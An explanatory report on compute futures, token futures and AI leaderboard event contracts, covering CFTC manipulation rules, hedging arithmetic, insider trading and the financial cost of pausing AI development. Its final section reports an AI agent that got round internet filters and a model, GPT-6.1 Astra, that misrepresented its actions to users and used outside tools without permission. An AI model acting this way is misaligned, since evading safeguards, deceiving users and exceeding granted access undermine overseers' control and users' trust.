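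Like CME, several American rivals are waiting to launch futures on computing power. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has announced GPU futures with Ornn, another compute-price firm, according to the notes in Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026). Nodal Exchange, best known for electricity contracts, has chosen Compute Desk's indices. Nodal and Architect, a newer exchange company, are seeking approval, according to Srinivasan's *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026).

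Reports differ on whether Kalshi, a prediction-market operator, already offers a product like CME's or only plans one. In August CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why CME's contracts faced a long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*. In November 聯合新聞網 listed Kalshi among the companies that had announced plans for such products. Both reports may be right if Kalshi already lists event contracts on GPU prices and wants to add futures contracts.

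| Product | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| PM MTF futures on four Nvidia chips | Trading since 3 December, for professional members only |
| CME futures on the H100 and B200 | Awaiting approval, with the review running to 8 January 2027 |
| Nodal and Architect futures | Awaiting approval |
| ICE futures with Ornn | Announced |
| Kalshi | One report of an existing contract, another of a planned one |
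| Perpetual futures on compute | The CFTC has asked for comments on them |

Perpetual futures began on offshore cryptocurrency exchanges. The CFTC approved US-listed crypto perpetuals in May 2026 and perpetuals on single shares in early November, and CME is suing to overturn the May decision, according to Reuters' *Trump administration's embrace of "perp" futures sets off risk alarms*. An offshore exchange could list a compute perpetual without waiting for the CFTC if it excluded American customers. A developer planning a training run would probably find it an awkward hedge, because a perpetual tracks the current price and the developer wants to fix the price for particular months. The regular payments between buyers and sellers would also add an unpredictable cost.

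### Core Principle 3

Most of the delay comes from Core Principle 3, the rule in the US Commodity Exchange Act against listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. Before listing a new contract, an exchange must submit its terms to the CFTC and either certify that the contract complies or ask for approval.

For a cash-settled contract, the test applies mainly to the settlement price, which must be reliable, timely and drawn from a cash market that is liquid and hard to manipulate. In its request, the CFTC took the preliminary view that compute may not meet this test. Buyers and sellers negotiate most large deals in private, prices vary widely by provider, region and type of contract, and a few dominant companies may have a lot of power over prices.

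A hypothetical example shows why the CFTC is worried. Suppose a cloud provider has bought 60,000 compute futures, so it gains $438,000 for each cent the index rises, and its own posted price makes up a fifth of the index. If it raises that price by 50 cents just before settlement, the index rises by 10 cents and the provider gains $4.38 million. It might lose very little business, because most of its customers pay fixed rates under long reservations rather than the posted price.

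The CFTC's questions cover this trick and some subtler ones. A provider could steer capacity towards or away from a venue whose transactions enter the index, or refuse to trade while the index compiler is watching. The CFTC asks what safeguards would prevent this. Core Principle 4 requires exchanges to watch for manipulation and prevent it, and the CFTC asks whether an exchange should therefore have to arrange to share information with every provider whose prices enter the index. It also asks whether it should allow a contract whose settlement data it may be unable to observe or verify.

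An index based on completed transactions would be harder to manipulate, since a false transaction needs a willing partner and usually costs money. Compute Desk (2026) says it builds its indices from verified private deals for bulk, reserved capacity, the way companies trade most compute today. But the release from its European partner also lists published neocloud prices as an input. Those prices may be necessary on days with few deals, but they are also the easiest input for a provider to change.

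### Hedging a training run

Suppose a developer plans to rent 10,000 H100s for six months, starting next spring. It needs

10,000 × 730 × 6 = 43.8 million GPU-hours,

which is 60,000 contracts, or 10,000 for each month. If rents rise by 50 cents an hour before it books the chips, the run will cost $21.9 million more.

To hedge, the developer buys the 60,000 contracts today at $3.00. If the price rises to $3.50, it gains $21.9 million on the futures, which covers the extra rent. If the price falls to $2.50, it saves $21.9 million on rent and loses the same amount on the futures. Either way it pays about $3.00 per GPU-hour, which makes budgeting easier. Under CME's planned schedule, a customer who isn't an exchange member would pay $5.50 per contract to trade and $1.35 at cash settlement. The total would be $411,000, or just under one cent per GPU-hour, before the broker's charges.

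When the price falls, the developer pays its futures losses daily through margin but saves on rent only once the run begins. It could owe up to $21.9 million months before it sees any of the savings.

The arithmetic also leaves out basis risk, a concern that Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* raises about GPU futures. CME's index tracks on-demand rents at neoclouds, but a developer that reserves a year of chips from a hyperscaler may pay a rate that changes less than the index, and later.

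Finance has a standard way to choose the size of an imperfect hedge. Let σS be the standard deviation of changes in the developer's own rent, which measures how far they typically stray from their average. Let σF be the same measure for the futures price, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. If the developer buys futures on h GPU-hours for every hour it will rent, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of its cost per hour is

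σS² + h²σF² − 2hρσSσF.

The hedge ratio that makes this as small as possible is

h = ρ × σS ÷ σF,

and with that ratio the remaining variance is

σS² × (1 − ρ²).

With a correlation of 0.7, the best possible hedge removes only 49% of the variance (ρ² = 0.49). The typical swing in dollars is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks by only about 29%.

Suppose the developer's rent typically moves by $0.40 over the period and the futures price by $0.50. The best ratio is then 0.7 × 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.56, or 33,600 contracts.

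| Hedge, at a correlation of 0.7 | Typical swing in total cost | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $17.5 million | 0% |
| 33,600 contracts | $12.5 million | 49% |
| 60,000 contracts | $15.8 million | 19% |

Matching every hour of compute with an hour of futures leaves more risk here than the smaller position does, even though it seems more cautious. To halve the typical swing, the developer would need a correlation of about 0.87.

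No one can confidently predict the correlation, because the indices are young and a developer might have only a handful of its own large deals to compare with them. A correlation measured in ordinary months could also break down during an industry-wide pause, when a developer might need the hedge most.

### If Tarn pauses

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has leased 10,000 H100s at a fixed $3.00 an hour for the six months in which it might have to pause. During a pause it would rent them out, and if the market rate had dropped to $2.40, it would lose $26.3 million. Tarn could offset that loss by selling 60,000 futures at $3.00 beforehand, which would gain $26.3 million from the same drop. This trade and the options below are illustrations. CME has proposed only futures, so Tarn would have to find a private seller for any option.

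Deciding when to sell is difficult. Before the test, Tarn doesn't know whether it will pause, and it will need the chips itself if it doesn't. Suppose it sells futures early, passes no threshold, and the market price rises to $3.80. It loses $35 million on the futures and has no spare chips to rent out at the higher price. If it waits until the pause begins, the price may already have fallen.

Put options suit Tarn better because it can let them lapse. Puts on all 43.8 million GPU-hours, with a strike of $3.00 and a premium of $0.25 per GPU-hour, would cost about $11 million. They would pay $26.3 million if the market price were $2.40 and nothing if it were $3.80.

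Puts on a rental index would protect Tarn if rental prices fell, but not if its chips went unrented. If it could rent out only 60% of its hours at $2.40, it would collect $63 million against a lease bill of $131 million. Even after the puts paid out, Tarn would be short by about $42 million, not counting the premium it paid for them.

A pause by Tarn alone might not lower the price. Other developers could take over its 10,000 chips within days, and in a tight market Tarn might even rent them out at a profit. Compute futures are better suited to hedging a pause by much of the industry, which could push rents down sharply just as Tarn and the other paused developers were trying to rent out their chips.

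Call options could help Tarn restart. Suppose its lease ends during the pause and it will need 10,000 chips when it resumes. Calls with a strike price of $3.00 and a premium of $0.25 would again cost about $11 million, and they would pay $35 million if the price reached $3.80. The calls settle in cash, but Tarn needs 10,000 chips in one place, with fast connections between them. In a severe shortage, it might have the money and still be unable to restart on time. Compute Desk is raising money partly to build technology for physical delivery, which could eventually help.

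None of these trades gives Tarn a reason to keep its promise. In the earlier comparison between pausing and forfeiting a bond, the hedge paid Tarn only if it paused. A put on compute pays the same amount when rents fall, whether Tarn pauses or breaks its promise and keeps training. It might still keep Tarn solvent during a pause, which could matter to a board deciding whether the company can afford one.

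### Oil, electricity and ageing chips

CME compares compute with oil, which also went from private spot deals to a global derivatives market. But traders can store oil, which keeps its prices for different months close together, whereas an unused GPU-hour is lost. If analysts expect a compute shortage in June, the June future can rise to twice the May price, because no one can buy hours in May and save them to sell in June.

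Electricity is a closer match, and the CFTC cites it as a historical precedent. Companies can't store power cheaply in bulk, yet electricity futures trade actively. Grid operators in many regions run auctions and publish a price for each hour and location, an advantage that compute lacks. A megawatt-hour is also the same whichever power station produced it. Compute's closest equivalents to those auctions are the small online marketplaces where customers rent chips at spot prices, but the largest deals don't pass through them.

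Compute isn't quite as perishable as power, because the chip lasts for years. Traders can therefore roughly check the price of long-dated futures against the cost of owning a chip. At $3.00 an hour, 36 monthly contracts on one chip add up to $78,840 of rent. If buying, housing and powering an H100 for three years cost much less than that, investors could buy chips and sell futures against them. Their selling would eventually push the futures price down, but slowly, because they would need to obtain chips, a building and a power connection. They would also have to keep each chip rented for nearly every hour to earn the full amount.

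Futures tied to a specific chip can become a poor hedge as the chip becomes obsolete. A barrel of oil will be as useful in 2029 as it is now, whereas an H100 will compete with several newer generations. Its rental price could collapse while frontier developers are still bidding up the price of the latest chips. A developer that bought H100 futures in 2026 to hedge a training run in 2029 might lose money on them and also pay more for the run. Exchanges can add a contract for each new chip, as the Cyprus venue has done with the B300, but this divides trading among more contracts, and each new index starts with no price history.

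Futures appeal to lenders partly because GPUs age. Lenders have financed many data centres with GPUs as collateral, and 金融界 notes that they could use futures to hedge a fall in the chips' value. However, a loan of more than three years would outlast CME's furthest contract.

Rents are also a limited measure of how fast AI is improving. Suppose a new training method halves the compute that a given model needs. A run that used 43.8 million GPU-hours at $3.00 an hour cost $131 million. With the new method it takes 21.9 million hours and costs only $99 million, even if rents rise to $4.50. Traders who sold futures would lose money in this case, whether they expected progress to stall or expected better methods to reduce the demand for chips. Compute prices and model capability both rose, but a trader could easily have got the reasons wrong.

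Compute prices can rise for reasons that have little to do with AI models. According to the company release *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026), US voters backed restrictions on new data centres in the elections of 3 November. Such restrictions would tend to raise compute rents by limiting supply, and they might also slow development. A regulator could then misread high prices as a sign of fast progress when development was slowing.

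### Whether compute futures would speed up AI

Supporters of these markets mostly want AI development to go faster. CFTC chairman Michael Selig said in the agency's press release that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics can get access to compute. According to *Can't Get Enough Compute* (Kutler, 2026), Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, expects hedging tools to reduce the cost of capital and make AI companies more competitive. DRW backs Silicon Data, so Wilson has a stake in the outcome, but his reasoning is conventional.

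Suppose a data-centre company borrows $1 billion to buy chips and will repay the loan from rents that could fall by half. The lender charges 11% interest because of that risk. If the company sells futures to fix most of its rental income, the lender might accept 9%, which saves $20 million a year. Projects that were slightly too risky at 11% then go ahead. More chips come into service, rents fall, and developers can afford larger training runs. These figures are invented, but lenders to power stations and oil producers reason this way.

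A compute futures market would make it cheaper for Tarn to pause for six months, but it would also help Tarn's competitors build data centres all year round.

The effect may be modest. Cheaper loans don't produce more chips if the factories are already full, and they don't secure power connections or the support of local voters. The largest technology companies can pay for much of their construction from profits, so the savings would go mainly to smaller cloud companies. A futures market can also discourage building. If contracts for 2028 traded at half of today's rent, lenders would have a public warning of a glut and might refuse loans they would otherwise have made.

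The market would also have to be large to change much. Hedging only 10,000 chips for six months takes 60,000 contracts, and thin trading could make even that position expensive to build. If the market does become liquid, some acceleration seems likely, because construction companies and their lenders need to hedge steadily, while a developer needs to hedge a pause only occasionally.

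## Contracts that pay on token prices and benchmark scores

Compute is an input to AI, and its price can fall while models get better. Contracts on what models produce would avoid that problem. Developers charge most business customers by the token, a fragment of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads or writes. A contract could follow the price of tokens or the scores that models earn on public leaderboards. Token contracts are still proposals, but leaderboard contracts already trade.

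### A standard token

*AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) sets out a full design for a futures contract on AI tokens. The price of output from a model as good as GPT-4 fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $1.50 in early 2025. Xing expects prices to rise again once robots, self-driving cars and business software need more tokens than data centres can supply. Companies that build products on other firms' models would then want protection from the higher prices.

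A token from a weak model is worth less than a token from a strong one, so the contract must specify a minimum quality, much as oil contracts limit sulphur content. Xing defines the Standard Inference Token (SIT) as one token from a model that scores at least 86% on MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge), 67% on HumanEval (short programming tasks) and 92% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). These thresholds correspond to GPT-4-Turbo's performance in January 2024.

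Each contract covers one million SIT and settles in cash. In Xing's price model, one contract would initially be worth about $2, against $2,190 for the compute future in the earlier examples. A firm that spends $1 million a year on tokens would need about 500,000 contracts. Xing also wants official market makers (dealers who must keep quoting prices) to have $50 million in capital and to quote for at least 50 contracts at a time, which is an order of about $100. The contract is too small, but an exchange could easily make it larger.

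The conversion between models is harder to fix. If a provider charges P per million tokens and its model scores S, the SIT-equivalent price is

P × (standard score ÷ S).

Xing doesn't specify how to combine the three tests, so this example assumes the exchange takes a simple average, which makes the standard score 81.7. A frontier model that scores a perfect 100 and costs $20 per million tokens then has an adjusted price of $16.33. No model can score above 100, so the conversion can never lower the price by more than about 18%, however much better the expensive model is.

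The index would therefore move whenever customers changed models. Suppose a standard model costs $1 and the frontier model's share of all tokens rises from 10% to 30%. The average adjusted price goes from $2.53 to $5.60, although no price has changed. A firm that had bought futures to cover its use of the $1 model would make a large profit at the seller's expense, with no increase in its own costs to offset.

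Tokens are also a poor measure of work. A model that reasons at length before answering may use ten times as many tokens as one that answers directly, so it can cost more per answer even if its price per token is lower.

### The index and the margin rules

Contracts would settle against a Token Price Index, a volume-weighted average of the providers' adjusted prices. No provider's weight may exceed 30%, so the index needs at least four providers.

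Suppose one provider sells 60% of all tokens at $4 and four smaller ones sell 10% each at $2. The average token costs $3.20. If the large provider's weight is capped at 30% and the rest is shared among the smaller providers, the index is $2.60. When the large provider raises its price by $1, the average cost rises by 60 cents but the index rises by only 30 cents. The cap therefore halves both that provider's influence on the index and the protection a typical buyer gets against its price rises.

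A provider with a 30% weight could still move the index by changing its prices just before settlement, much as a cloud company could with compute futures. Xing therefore recommends limits on position size, especially for model providers.

Traders would deposit an initial margin of 8% to 12% of the contract's value, according to the formula

max(3 × σ × √T × V, minimum),

where σ is annual volatility over the last 20 days, T is the holding period in years and V is the contract's value. At 40% volatility and a holding period of one trading day, the formula gives 7.6%, so an 8% minimum would apply. If daily price changes followed a bell curve, a deposit of three standard deviations would cover about 99.7% of them.

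Xing's own price model includes about three sudden jumps a year, so its price changes don't follow a bell curve. With the paper's parameters, roughly two-thirds of those jumps would move the token price by more than 12%. One such jump could use up a losing trader's entire deposit when a contract is near expiry and tracks the index closely. Trading halts at moves of 15% and 25% would give the trader time to find more cash but wouldn't reduce the loss.

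### The simulated hedge

The price model describes X, the natural logarithm of the token price:

dX = κ(θ − X)dt + σdW + JdN.

The first term pulls the price back towards a long-term trend, θ, at a speed set by κ. With κ at 2.5, half of any gap between the price and the trend closes in about 3.3 months (Xing gives 2.8). The second term adds small random movements with an annual volatility of 40%. The third adds the jumps, which average +10% with a standard deviation of 25%. The trend falls by about 30% a year, with a small seasonal swing.

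Xing presents these values as calibrated, but the simulation assumes a much slower decline than the only price history the paper gives, a fall from $60 to $1.50 that works out to about 84% a year.

Xing simulated 10,000 token price paths for 2026 to 2028. In about 15% of them the price more than doubled at some point, and in about 3% it swung by more than a factor of five. In the baseline scenario, a firm that bought futures on 85% of its tokens cut the standard deviation of its twelve-month costs from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens, which reduced the variance by 87%.

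The paper's results don't support its main claim that futures reduce the standard deviation of costs by 62% to 78%. If a hedge removes a share E of the variance, the standard deviation falls by 1 − √(1 − E).

| Scenario | Variance removed, per Xing | Resulting fall in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast technical progress | 78% | 53% |
| Baseline | 87% | 64% |
| Explosion in demand | 91% | 70% |

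The unhedged $1.80 is hard to reproduce too. With λ as the number of jumps a year, and μ and s as their mean and standard deviation, the long-run variance of X is

(σ² + λ(μ² + s²)) ÷ 2κ = (0.16 + 3 × 0.0725) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.076.

The standard deviation is then about 27%, or roughly 55 cents at a price of $2. That is less than a third of the paper's figure, which leaves much less risk to hedge.

Even a simulation with consistent numbers couldn't show whether the hedge would work in practice. Xing calculates the futures price from the simulated token price, so the two move together by construction. This helps explain why the hedge still removed 80% to 89% of the variance when Xing varied the pace of algorithmic improvement. The simulation also leaves out firms whose suppliers' prices differ from the index and providers that manipulate their prices. By the hedge-ratio formula, removing 87% of the variance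 requires a correlation of 0.93 between a firm's own costs and the futures price. Only real trading would show whether firms get close to that.

The simulation also assumes that someone will sell the futures. A firm can manage the risk of rising prices in other ways, such as signing a fixed-price agreement with a developer or switching to a cheaper model, though Xing thinks buyers have no alternative to futures.

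### Plans in Shanghai and Washington

Xing suggests launching token futures in 2027 or 2028. The Shanghai Futures Exchange was already in the early stages of designing them in May 2026, partly because of rivalry with the United States, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *China works on AI token futures market, sources say, in race with US*. The sources gave no launch date, and it was unclear when the exchange would ask for approval. Chinese models produce enough tokens to trade. According to official data, daily use exceeded 140 trillion by the end of March, about 1,000 times the level at the start of 2024.

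The plan has made little visible progress since. On 2 June Shanghai's government promised in a policy document to prepare for electricity and computing-power futures, but Yicai Global's article on the document, *Shanghai to Launch New Electricity, Computing Power Futures* (2026), doesn't mention tokens. On 15 October the exchange's chairman, Tian Xiangyang, named liquefied natural gas, corrugated paper and electricity as products in its pipeline, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

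In *全球算力金融化加速，上海如何下好先手棋*, a commentary also published by Yicai, Zhang Jiaxu and Xia Ji (2026) describe the obstacles to such futures in China. The market for computing power is small, and the legal status of computing power as property is vague. Four firms publish price indices, but their quotes for the same unit of compute have differed by more than $2 an hour and have sometimes moved in opposite directions. Zhang and Xia also cite Xing's 62% to 78% figure as preliminary theoretical support for token futures, so it has already reached people who might design the real product.

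The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group associated with a cryptocurrency-derivatives exchange, asked the US CFTC on 20 October to permit contracts on inference token prices as well as chip rents, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026).

### Intelligence futures

Intelligence futures, a more ambitious proposal, cover a set quantity of AI work for a future month. One contract might be for a billion tokens from a model as good as GPT-5, and another for 100 hours of expert-level legal analysis. A developer could sell these contracts to fix part of its revenue before it builds a data centre, and a law firm could buy them to fix its costs.

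Supporters also hope that the prices would show how AI is progressing, especially when compared with the price of compute. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces two million tokens in that time, so the compute for a million tokens costs $1.50. If a better method doubles the output, that cost falls to 75 cents while the chip's rent stays the same. A trader who followed both markets would notice an improvement that compute futures alone would not show.

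But token prices can also fall because developers sell below cost to win customers, which Xing believes they often do. Semafor quotes the chief executive of a large data-centre operator who also thinks developers are "massively underpricing" tokens. If they are right, the gap between the two prices would partly measure how much money developers' investors are willing to lose.

Critics doubt that enough customers would want the hedge. Many firms can't predict how much AI they will need next year, and a researcher may not know how much computing an experiment takes until it is over. But developers already forecast demand when they decide to build data centres, and a customer could hedge only the minimum it is sure to need. Critics also point out that buyers can switch suppliers when one becomes expensive. Switching protects them when a single supplier raises its prices, but not during an industry-wide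 shortage, when a hedge would be most useful.

Settlement is a bigger obstacle. A GPT-5-equivalent token has the same grading problem as the SIT, and an hour of expert-level work is even harder to define. A model might do a lawyer's day of research in ten minutes and get one important case wrong. Somebody would have to decide how many expert hours had been delivered, and that decision would be as open to dispute as other contested measures of capability.

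### Event contracts on leaderboards

An event contract avoids some of these problems by choosing one public number and ignoring everything that the number leaves out. LM Arena, formerly the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, shows people two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. On that scale, a model that is d points ahead of another should win this share of their contests:

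1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 25 points means winning 53.6% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

Kalshi, the prediction-market operator, lists event contracts on these scores. *AISPIKE*, the official terms for one contract, covers the overall Arena scores of all models between the contract's issue and a stated date. Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time each day and ignores revisions made after the contract expires. Kalshi has also published terms for two other contracts. One depends on whether a named organisation has the top-ranked model on any day before a deadline. The other uses the rankings on LiveBench, a different benchmark site, to decide which company has the best model for coding.

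The terms are precise, but they can make a payout depend on a difference that may be noise. In a contract on which model ranks first on a given date, Kalshi uses "Rank (UB)", a ranking that treats models as tied if the difference between them could easily be chance. Ties go to the model with the higher Arena score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Suppose one model scores 1510 and another 1506, each with a margin of error of seven points. The two are correctly ranked as tied, but the tie-break still decides the payout by the four-point difference.

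InGame, a trade publication, reports that exchanges certify compliance themselves for virtually all prediction-market contracts, without asking for the CFTC's approval. Semafor reports that traders on Kalshi were already betting on chip rents, and at one point gave a 40% chance that a B200 would rent for at least $5.91 an hour that Friday.

### What a price of 87 cents implies

*AI capability growth before July?*, a listing on the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, offered contracts on the highest Arena score any model would reach before 1 July 2026. In one snapshot, "at least 1500" stood at 99%, "at least 1525" at 87% and "at least 1550" at 67%.

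A buyer of the middle contract at 87 cents receives $1 or nothing. If p is the chance that a model reaches 1525, the average profit is

p − 0.87,

so the contract is worth buying only if the buyer thinks the chance is above 87%. With a fee of one cent, the chance has to be above 88%. Trading costs also blur the figure. If the best buyer offers 85 cents and the best seller asks for 89, someone who believes the chance is 88% has no reason to trade.

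Subtracting each of the three prices from the next gives a rough forecast of the best score that is more informative than any single price.

| Highest score before 1 July 2026 | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| Below 1500 | 1% |
| 1500 to 1524 | 12% |
| 1525 to 1549 | 20% |
| 1550 or more | 67% |

Traders also gave a 77% chance (67 ÷ 87) that some model would reach 1550 by the deadline if any model reached 1525 by then.

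Solflare's listing gives no trading volume, so a reader can't tell whether one small order could move the price or millions of dollars support it. The price also doesn't measure how useful models will be. Arena scores compare models with one another, so a score of 1525 has no meaning outside the leaderboard. The contract also settles on scores with "style control" removed. That setting adjusts for features such as length and formatting, so without it a model can gain points by writing long, attractively laid-out answers.

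Each threshold is informative only for a short time. Robinhood's *AI capability growth this year?* shows 1500, 1550 and 1600 at one cent each for the previous edition, which had a deadline of 1 January 2026. In the next edition, 1500 was almost certain. A company that wanted protection for three years would have to keep buying contracts with new thresholds, at prices it couldn't know in advance.

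### Who controls the score

Developers choose which models to submit and when, and the leaderboard's rules have sometimes helped them pick a flattering result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions privately on the Arena and publish only the best. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which a developer can use to train a model to please Arena voters. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

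Private testing can matter even when the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true strength, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of them will score about 20 points above the average, and the thresholds on Solflare are only 25 points apart. More votes would gradually remove the gain due to luck, but a contract on whether a model *ever* reached 1525 would already have paid.

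Timing is easier to control. Suppose a developer has a model that will score 1530 and buys two million "no" contracts on 1525 at 13 cents each, for $260,000. It then moves the release from late June to early July and collects $2 million. The law firm Seward & Kissel describes this way of making money in *When Content Becomes Confidential* (2026) as knowing the future because you control the outcome.

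A large developer would be unlikely to delay a product to make $1.74 million, since it would lose far more in sales, though this would be a very large sum for an employee. If the market grew large enough to hedge a developer's commitments, the possible profit would grow with it, and delaying a release might become worthwhile for the company too.

Traders who don't work for a developer could also try to manipulate the score. Members of the public cast the Arena's votes, so a trader who can recognise a model from its answers could vote for it repeatedly. The operators can filter suspicious votes, but a larger market would give people more reason to evade the filters. A contract on a score built from public votes may therefore be hard to defend under Core Principle 3, the rule against contracts that are easy to manipulate.

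### Inside information

Employees often know a release date or a test result weeks before the public. In February 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* carried a Wired report that OpenAI had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades, so the case may not have involved leaderboards.

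Evidence of insider trading on AI releases is weaker. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* mentions 77 suspicious positions since March 2023 and says that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing looks suspicious but doesn't prove that the traders had inside information. Kalshi's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, says in Semafor's *Kalshi investigates insider trading, a first for prediction markets* that his team clears the vast majority of the trades its system flags.

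Prosecutors have brought a stronger case against a Google security engineer, though it concerns search data rather than an AI model. In May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo with using unpublished figures on search trends to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Mondaq's *The House Always Wins*. By July he was one of only two people US authorities had criminally prosecuted for abusing prediction markets, and Mondaq's *The High Price Of Insider Information* notes that both were contesting the charges.

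The CFTC's power over such trades rests mainly on misappropriation, the use of information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. An employee who secretly bets on an employer's unreleased model fits that description well. Mondaq's *Do Your Insider Trading Policies Cover The Prediction Markets?* explains that prosecutors can also use the wire-fraud statute, and that securities law may cover some contracts tied to a public company's shares.

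A developer that trades on its own plans is a harder case, because it owes itself no duty of confidentiality. Farmers and oil companies also use private knowledge of their own business when they hedge, and this isn't treated as theft. But a contract's terms may be stricter than the law. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* bars trading by employees of the organisation that supplies the score, and by anyone who holds "material, non-public information" about it. A developer with an unreleased model would usually hold such information.

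Kalshi has tried to enforce its rules before trades take place. Sweet (2026) reports in *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* that, from June 2026, the company scores new markets for the risk of insider trading, asks customers in the riskiest ones where they work, and blocks those it presumes to be insiders. Kalshi claims that its screening tools have stopped at least 100 potential insider trades. But in most cases it checks a customer's answer only after something looks suspicious, and employees can still pass inside information to friends.

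Some people would rather let insiders trade. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that the platforms have courted people with inside information because their bets make prices more accurate. A regulator who only wanted the best forecast of the next model might agree, but a firm that wanted to hedge would not, because other traders would charge it more to cover the risk that they were trading with an insider.

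### Hedging or pricing a commitment

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, is about to pause for six months and would lose $20 million of business if a rival's model reached 1550 in that time. It could try to buy 20 million "yes" contracts at 67 cents each, for $13.4 million. If a rival's model reaches 1550, the contracts pay $20 million, a net gain of $6.6 million on the hedge. If none does, Tarn loses the $13.4 million. The hedge is expensive because traders already expect progress. Tarn would also have to comply with the rule on non-public information, which could be difficult just after a confidential test.

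The basis risk would also be large. Tarn loses business when customers prefer a rival's product, which might happen at an Arena score of 1540 or not until 1600. Under its terms, Kalshi will list new contracts according to the "risk management needs" of its members, but few businesses have losses that depend on an Arena score. Semafor's warning about compute futures, that a market without commercial users is mostly gambling, applies even more strongly here.

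Someone pricing a developer's commitment to pause can at best use a leaderboard contract to help estimate whether the developer will reach a dangerous level of capability. The contract's price can't show whether the developer would then pause. The price of a contract on Tarn having the top-ranked model might fall because traders expect Tarn to stop training, or because they expect Google to release a better model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an event contract on the pause itself.

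Token futures would react to a pause even less. The SIT fixes quality at the level of early 2024, and dozens of existing models could still supply that quality if frontier training stopped. If developers used their idle training chips to serve customers instead, token prices might fall. A customer that had bought token futures to hedge against a pause would then lose money on them.

These contracts could also reward faster development, depending on who holds them. Suppose Tarn owns a million "yes" contracts on 1525, bought at 87 cents each. Its new model is ready on 20 June, but the safety team asks for two more weeks of testing. Tarn makes $130,000 on the contracts if it releases the model before the deadline and loses $870,000 if it releases it after, so agreeing to the extra testing would leave it $1 million worse off. If Tarn held "no" contracts instead, it would profit from the delay,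 but it could also profit from holding back a model that was safe to release.

Token futures would have a weaker and slower effect. They could make borrowing cheaper, as compute futures might, and a developer that had sold them would earn extra if it then found a cheaper way to produce tokens. But they would not give the developer a financial reason to skip a test to meet a deadline. The simplest protection for leaderboard contracts is to ban developers and their staff from holding them. The ban would also have to cover any investor influential enough to press for an early release.

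## Hedging AI progress and the cost of restraint with shares

Token futures don't exist yet, and leaderboard contracts are too narrow to cover most losses. Shares are far easier to trade. Anthropic became the first publicly traded frontier AI company when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

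Fast progress harms workers whose tasks AI takes over and firms whose products it replaces, such as the translation agency in an earlier example. They could hedge by buying shares in AI companies, which should rise as their own income falls. When a developer holds back, its shareholders lose growth, its customers wait longer for a better model and its suppliers may get fewer orders. They could hedge by buying a rival's shares, which might rise when that developer slows down.

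Anthropic's accounts give an idea of what restraint could cost. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. If a pause kept revenue flat for a year when it would otherwise have grown by 10% a quarter, Anthropic would forgo about $19 billion in revenue. The remaining $68 billion would fall slightly short of the $69.8 billion due, though the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

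Dario Amodei has argued for accepting such costs. In a September essay, quoted in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. On the day of the listing, he promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Public shareholders who disagree can only sell or hedge, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes.

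### OpenAI's pause and its cancelled model

OpenAI bore some of these costs in September. It stopped training its most advanced models after an agent got round internet filters and used a public chatbot, and training was still on hold late in the month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI also cancelled the model's October release because it had failed safety and alignment tests. The model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions and used outside tools without permission, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news broke. OpenAI kept Astra's underlying model for further training, so it didn't lose everything it had spent.

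OpenAI has no listed shares, so the nearest evidence of what investors thought of the pause comes from its fundraising. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The pause may have contributed, but investors had also become wary of AI spending in general.

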